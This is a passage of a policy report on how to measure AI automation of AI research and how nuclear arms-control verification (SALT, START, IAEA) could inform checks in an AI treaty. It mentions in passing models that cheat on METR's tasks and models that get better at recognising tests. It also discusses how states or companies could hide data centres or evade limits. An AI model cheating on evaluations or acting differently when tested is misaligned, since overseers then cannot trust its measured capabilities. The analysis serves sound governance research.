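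Whether this meets Anthropic's yardstick depends on the word "attributable". Suppose progress has doubled, and AI is responsible for 60 percent of the increase and causes such as more computing power for the rest. The yardstick is met if the whole increase counts, but not if only AI's share does, because AI alone would have raised the rate to 1.6 times its old level. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, thought that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's safety policy appeared to have been crossed. According to Mowshowitz, the September system card had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, so Anthropic and METR were not far apart on the number. The interval also extends well below two, so METR's evidence does not rule out Anthropic's earlier answer.

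The result also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. Adding recent internal models raised one estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Anthropic had said in June that public tests could not show how much AI was speeding up work inside the laboratories.

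METR had unusually good access, but Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report and removed much of the evidence METR considered most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. According to METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and the public must rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

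Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason to withhold them, especially from a rival state. McCandlish also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

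### What researchers have proposed

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics and recommend using them together because each has weaknesses that others can offset. Some are experiments, such as giving the same tasks to people alone, to AI alone and to people working with AI. If AI alone did best, that would suggest more potential for automation. Such trials are expensive, and their results are hard to compare over time because participants differ in skill.

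Other metrics come from company records. One is the share of research spending that goes on computing. If a laboratory spends $600 million on computing and $400 million on staff, the share is 60 percent. This share should rise as AI replaces human work, but it would also rise if chips became more expensive. Another metric is the number of researchers, which may fall as automation increases, although a growing company could automate more of its work while hiring more people.

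Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive figures confidentially to governments, which might publish only industry totals. They think outsiders could start with headcount and how companies divide their computing power among different uses, because public sources already allow rough estimates of both.

### Computing capacity

Computing capacity is easier to observe because it is physical. AI companies need data centres full of specialised chips, and outsiders can look for the buildings, cooling equipment and power connections in satellite photographs and planning documents. They can combine this evidence with chip sales figures and company accounts. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta together probably used less than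 half.

The range from 10 to 15 percent is wide, since the upper figure is one and a half times the lower. Even an exact figure would not show how much of the capacity went to research, because the same chips can be used to train a new model, run an experiment or answer customers' questions.

OpenAI's figures for August 2026 show how quickly a company can change what its chips do. After security restrictions on Astra, its most advanced model, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59.2 percent in a week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the decline. These percentages imply that the total fell by only about 2 percent, which someone measuring the data centres' electricity use would probably not have noticed.

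The table compares the main measures. Its last two columns are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Measure | What an outsider can observe | Accuracy as a measure of automation | Ease of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Public code only | Low, because it leaves out ideas, review and results | Easy, by changing which code counts |
| Share of research that AI leads | Nothing without internal records | Medium, because it covers the whole process but relies on subjective ratings | Easy, by changing the rater's instructions or the weights |
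| OpenAI's "research intern" | Performance of released models on similar tasks | Low, because the definition has no pass mark | Very easy, because the company decides when it has met the goal |
| Agent-workdays | Nothing without internal logs | Low, because it counts running time | Easy, by leaving agents running |
| Staff surveys | Nothing without access to staff | Low with small samples | Easy, through the questions and the choice of staff |
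| METR's time horizon | A great deal, with access to the model | Medium for software tasks, but low when the model cheats often | Moderate, because the company chooses which model to submit |
| Speed-up in AI progress | Test scores of released models | Potentially high, but the range is wide and other causes are hard to separate | Moderate, by withholding scores of internal models |
| Computing capacity | Data centres and their power supply | Low, because chips have many uses | Hard to hide, but easy to switch between uses |

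## What the treaty rules suggest for an AI automation threshold

The most detailed comparison of nuclear arms control with a future AI agreement is *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Mauricio Baker did most of the work on it as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team. It reviews how states checked bans on acquiring nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet forces, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest verification system for each had no known major failures, but weaker ones failed. For years the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, concentrated on facilities that states had declared, and it missed secret ones in Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran.

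Baker thinks governments could probably manage the problems of verifying limits on large AI training runs. They would first have to develop ways to check chips without exposing what runs on them, and set up a modest inspection system that they could strengthen later. But a state could cross an automation threshold with models it has already trained, running on chips that also serve customers. Baker concedes in an appendix that nuclear arms control has "no obvious analogues" to checking how someone uses software or computer hardware.

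Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, outlines verification approaches he considers workable and argues that research now would lower their cost and ease security concerns. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, is more doubtful. He expects a state that fears spying to restrict what inspectors see, which would make its rival less sure that the state is complying. Opponents of the agreement would then use that doubt to demand more access, increasing the fear of spying. Better AI tools could make this worse by letting each side learn more from the same inspection data.

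Daley also recalls the test-ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, not a result from seismology. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

These works focus on inspecting chips and training runs. The AI versions of the treaty rules below are inferences from the treaty record, except where a named work proposes them. They assume an agreement that requires two rival states to take certain steps, such as admitting inspectors or pausing some training, once AI does more than an agreed amount of either side's AI research.

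### Counting every copy of a model

Under SALT II, every missile of a type counted as carrying several warheads once one of them had released several in a test. A similar rule for AI would count every copy of a model as an automated researcher once one copy had led a research project.

Radar could detect the missile test, but a model's research project runs on a company's own servers. A rival might learn of it from a spy, a former employee or the company itself. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish figures on automation voluntarily, and a rule that counted every copy of a model after one admission would give them a strong reason to stop publishing.

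The rule could also over-count. If a company runs 100,000 copies of a model and 5,000 of them do research, the total would be 20 times the true number. At the two missile fields in Ukraine, the Soviet Union accepted a count of 180 launchers, perhaps three times the number that held multiple-warhead missiles. It would be much harder to persuade a government to accept a rule that counts customer-service chatbots as researchers.

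SALT II also used the largest number of warheads a missile had released in tests. An AI version would rate each model by its best result on an agreed test, such as the longest research task it had completed. The missile rule worked because each side could see the other's tests. AI companies can test models in private, or discover what a model can do during ordinary use. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, adds that evaluators cannot currently establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities, and that models are getting better at recognising tests.

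A company that wanted a low rating could get one by testing less. START I dealt with the same problem by setting a minimum warhead count based on a new missile's throw-weight. An AI agreement could set a similar minimum based on training, so that any model trained with more than an agreed amount of computation would count as able to lead research, whatever its test scores. A rival might be able to estimate the computation used in the largest training runs from the number of chips and their power supply.

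The two sides would still have to choose the amount. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Four of them would ban training above a set amount of computation, but the limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 arithmetic operations, a thousandfold difference. None of these limits is a threshold for research automation, but the range shows that the need for verification does little to determine the number.

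### Counting every large site

The United States could not tell which silos in the two Ukrainian fields held multiple-warhead missiles, so SALT II counted every silo there as holding one. An AI agreement could likewise presume that every data centre above a certain size does automated research unless its owner shows otherwise. This rule would be the easiest for a rival to check, because the rival would only have to find the data centres.

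Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the visible signs of a data centre disappear at smaller sizes. They measure size by the equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

| H100 equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Large cooling plant, unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
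| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning equipment |

Satellites reliably find the largest sites but may miss the others. The evidence for this size cutoff is thin, since it comes from one image-recognition program that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may do better. Deliberate concealment would make sites harder to find, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites with as many as 100,000 chips.

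Researchers can do important work on far fewer chips. Scher cites a study which found that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. That is less than a thousandth of the smallest cluster that satellites can reliably find. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers eventually need a big cluster to test them. The presumption would catch these later, large-scale stages of research but miss much of the early work.

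### Making some sites look different

SALT II let a state exclude an aircraft from the bomber count if a visible feature, such as the lack of a bomb bay, showed that it could not do a bomber's job. For a data centre, the equivalent feature might be a pattern of electricity use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a meter outside the chips can detect training hidden in a workload declared as inference (running a finished model). The method works for synchronous training, in which many chips update a model in step. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) looks for differences between training and inference in the current supplied to the chips.

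Both methods require access to the site, and neither would show whether automated research happens there. An AI agent that reads papers, plans experiments and writes code runs as inference, so a data centre could house thousands of automated researchers and still pass a test for hidden training. The meter would be more useful for detecting the agents' experiments when those involve training on many chips.

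Controlling which models a site can run would come closer to removing a bomber's bomb bay. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* suggests proving that the model a company uses for internal research is a specific one that has passed certain tests. Amodo builds verification equipment, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. Scher discusses chips that would run only models on an approved list, but warns that the nearest precedent, copy protection for films and software, has a poor record. The list would also have to exclude every model capable of research, and tests cannot establish that a model lacks that ability.

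### What counts as a new model

SALT II used a five percent test to decide when a modified missile counted as new. A similar rule for AI could require a fresh assessment whenever a model's size, training computation or agreed test score changed by more than five percent.

The dispute over the SS-25 lasted partly because the two sides had never recorded the weight of the older SS-13. AI developers could avoid a similar gap in the record by depositing a cryptographic fingerprint of each model, a short code calculated from its files. If anyone altered the files, the code would no longer match. But a mismatch would show only that the files had changed, not how much, because a trivial correction would also change the code.

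Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare cover changes to existing models. One prohibits more than 10^23 operations of additional training, a tenth of its limit for training a new model. The other requires a licence for any modification that increases capability, without setting a numerical threshold. American and Soviet negotiators likewise argued in 1972 over whether "significantly" was enough or the text needed a percentage. A numerical limit would be easier to enforce, provided inspectors could see the training records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors could rerun a declared workload to confirm that it happened as the owner said.

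Even an exact record of training would miss some improvements. Daley points out that reasoning models can gain abilities by using more computation on each answer, without a new training run. A model could stay within every limit of a five percent test on its files and still become much better at research, just as a missile could become far more accurate without counting as new under SALT II.

A percentage can also be a poor limit when the total is growing. Scher suggests, for example, that an agreement might cap computer code at five percent of a model's training data. A developer training on 10 trillion tokens (the fragments into which a model divides text) could then include 500 billion tokens of code, and doubling the total would allow a trillion. Scher combines the cap with a maximum score on tests of AI research, which would help only if the tests were reliable.

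### A promise and a production cap

The Soviet Union kept the Backfire bomber out of the treaty count but promised to limit its range and production. A state might similarly refuse to count its military or commercial AI systems but promise not to use them for AI research and to limit how many advanced chips it installs each year.

A rival could not observe whether the state kept the first promise. Scher proposes that at least five employees from different parts of a company regularly sign statements that no prohibited research is under way. This would be cheap, and the threat of prosecution might deter some people from lying, but a government that ordered secret research could protect those who lied. Scher expects the method to fail against a highly competent adversary.

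The cap on chips would be easier to check. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need, and only one makes the most advanced lithography machines for producing chips. Existing chips would be a bigger problem. Public information can link about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for after further tracing.

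A cap could also give a rival more time to respond to cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading country and one six months behind. Computing capacity doubles every six months during the pause, so a country that secretly resumes development can advance faster the longer the pause has lasted. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.74 months after two years. These figures depend on illustrative assumptions, but the mechanism is plausible. Slower growth in chips would weaken it.

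### Two states with eight sites

Suppose State A has five similar data centres and uses two for automated research, while State B has three and uses all three for it.

| Method | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| True count | 2 | 3 |
| Type rule, once each side has evidence about one site | 5 | 3 |
| Type rule, if A makes its other three sites verifiably different | 2 | 3 |

A is ahead under the type rule, although B has more research sites. B would probably insist on the rule, because B loses nothing under it. A would probably call the problem artificial, as Gromyko did with the missile fields.

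Before the type rule could count A's sites, B would need evidence that at least one of them did automated research. If A kept its work secret while B published its own, the rule would count none of A's sites and all three of B's. Presuming that every site counts would avoid rewarding secrecy, and would give the same totals as the type rule does when B has that evidence, five for A and three for B.

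To bring its count down to two, A would have to make the other three sites different in a way that limited their use. A distinctive roof would not be enough, since A could send research work to those sites over a network the same day. A could instead lock the chips to approved models, slow the connections between them to hinder large-scale training, and let B's inspectors install power meters. A would lose flexibility, and B would learn something about A's industry.

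The loss could be large. Suppose each of A's sites has 100,000 chips, and customers leave half the chips at the three other sites idle for eight hours a night. Without the restrictions, A could use those 150,000 chips for research during those hours. That is equivalent to 50,000 chips running around the clock, which would add a quarter to the capacity of its two research sites.

If A decided this was too expensive, all five of its sites would count, and it would have no reason to keep three of them out of research, since converting them wouldn't add to its total. The Soviet Union had the same opportunity at its missile fields in Ukraine.

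Counting sites also ignores their size. If each of B's sites had 300,000 chips, B would have 900,000 chips for automated research and A would have 200,000, but A would still have the higher count, with five sites to B's three. Counting this way would give each side a reason to build fewer, larger data centres, much as a limit on launchers encouraged missiles with more warheads.

### Where the comparison fails

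A state that wants to put warheads back on its missiles has to refit each one, which takes time. But a company can copy a model to another data centre as fast as its network allows, and the building will look the same, so an inspection result could be out of date within hours. Daley warns that inspectors have "information, not a warning" if they discover a prohibited training run only after someone has copied the model.

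The treaties also counted objects that inspectors could measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification depends on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and that there is no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI in advance. This is less of a problem for counting chips than for judging what a model can do.

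Private companies hold most of the relevant information, whereas the two Cold War governments controlled their own missiles. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, but each government would learn only about its own industry from them. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues recommend in *Who Watches?* that near-term agreements begin with government oversight of laboratories. Each government would still have to decide whether to trust the other's findings.

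Nuclear inspections give some reason to think that inspectors can keep company secrets. Baker quotes an IAEA history that found no substantiated case of the agency leaking confidential inspection data since 1970. But AI companies may have more to lose, because an inspector could reveal a valuable research idea in a single sentence.

Over-counting can also do more harm under a threshold that triggers new duties than under a treaty ceiling. When SALT II over-counted Soviet launchers, the error did little immediate harm because the Soviet Union was well below the ceiling. But if new duties began at four research sites, the type rule would impose them on State A even though it had only two.

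Measurement errors make false alarms likely over time. Suppose a state stays below the threshold, but each monthly measurement has a 5 percent chance of wrongly showing that it has crossed. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in two years is 71 percent. Requiring two high readings in a row would reduce that chance to about 5 percent, but would delay the response to a real crossing by a month.

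In Gan's model, the two countries can sustain their pause as long as a cheater would need at least 6.89 months to catch up, a condition that holds until month 18.9. If the response took a month longer, a rough interpolation between Gan's figures suggests that the pause would last only until about month 15.

AMC (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, proposes that unusual computing activity should trigger inspections automatically, so that no state has to accuse another. This addresses a real weakness, since according to Scher, states have never used their right to demand a short-notice inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But false alarms would also set off an automatic trigger, so the first consequence should be mild and easy to reverse, such as a request for records. More serious requirements, such as a pause in training, could wait until inspectors had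 confirmed the finding.

### A measure both sides can check

The main objection to all these rules is that a measure a rival can check may miss the danger or encourage cheating. A company could stay below a limit on computing capacity while using better methods to do more research with the same chips, or it could divide one large project among several sites. Daley accepts that a limit on training computation would be only a warning indicator, not a measure of capability.

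The treaty record strongly supports this objection. Under SALT I, the Soviet Union added warheads to its land-based missiles while its launcher total fell, and it deployed the much larger SS-19 despite the limit on silo size. In both cases, it increased the power that worried the United States without exceeding the agreed limits.

Defenders of simple measures can reply that an accurate figure can't settle a dispute if the rival can't confirm it. Throw-weight was a better guide to a missile's potential than silo size, but the two governments never agreed on how much the SS-25's throw-weight exceeded the SS-13's. American analysts could count Backfire bombers much more reliably than they could estimate their range. The United States could no longer check New START's more accurate warhead count after inspections and data exchanges ended.

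This reply is sound for disputes about whether a state has kept to the text, but weaker for disputes about whether the text is adequate. The Soviet Union appears to have kept to the limit on silo size, yet the argument over the SS-19 continued for years because critics cared about the missile rather than the silo. A limit on data centres could fail in the same way if both states complied but one automated its research much faster.

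On balance, the record favours starting with a limit on something both sides can observe, most likely large data centres and chips, and using internal measures such as Anthropic's to decide when to change the limit. Baker finds that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for strategic ones, and almost two decades passed between SALT I and START I.

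AI would leave much less time for this. The SALT I limits on missiles were meant to last five years. If computing capacity doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, it would grow about a thousandfold in that time. Negotiators could write later reductions into the text from the start, as they did in SALT II. But better methods will also reduce the number of chips dangerous research requires, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out. If that number falls well below 10,000, a rival will no longer be able to rely on satellites to find the sites, and the agreement will depend on access inside them.
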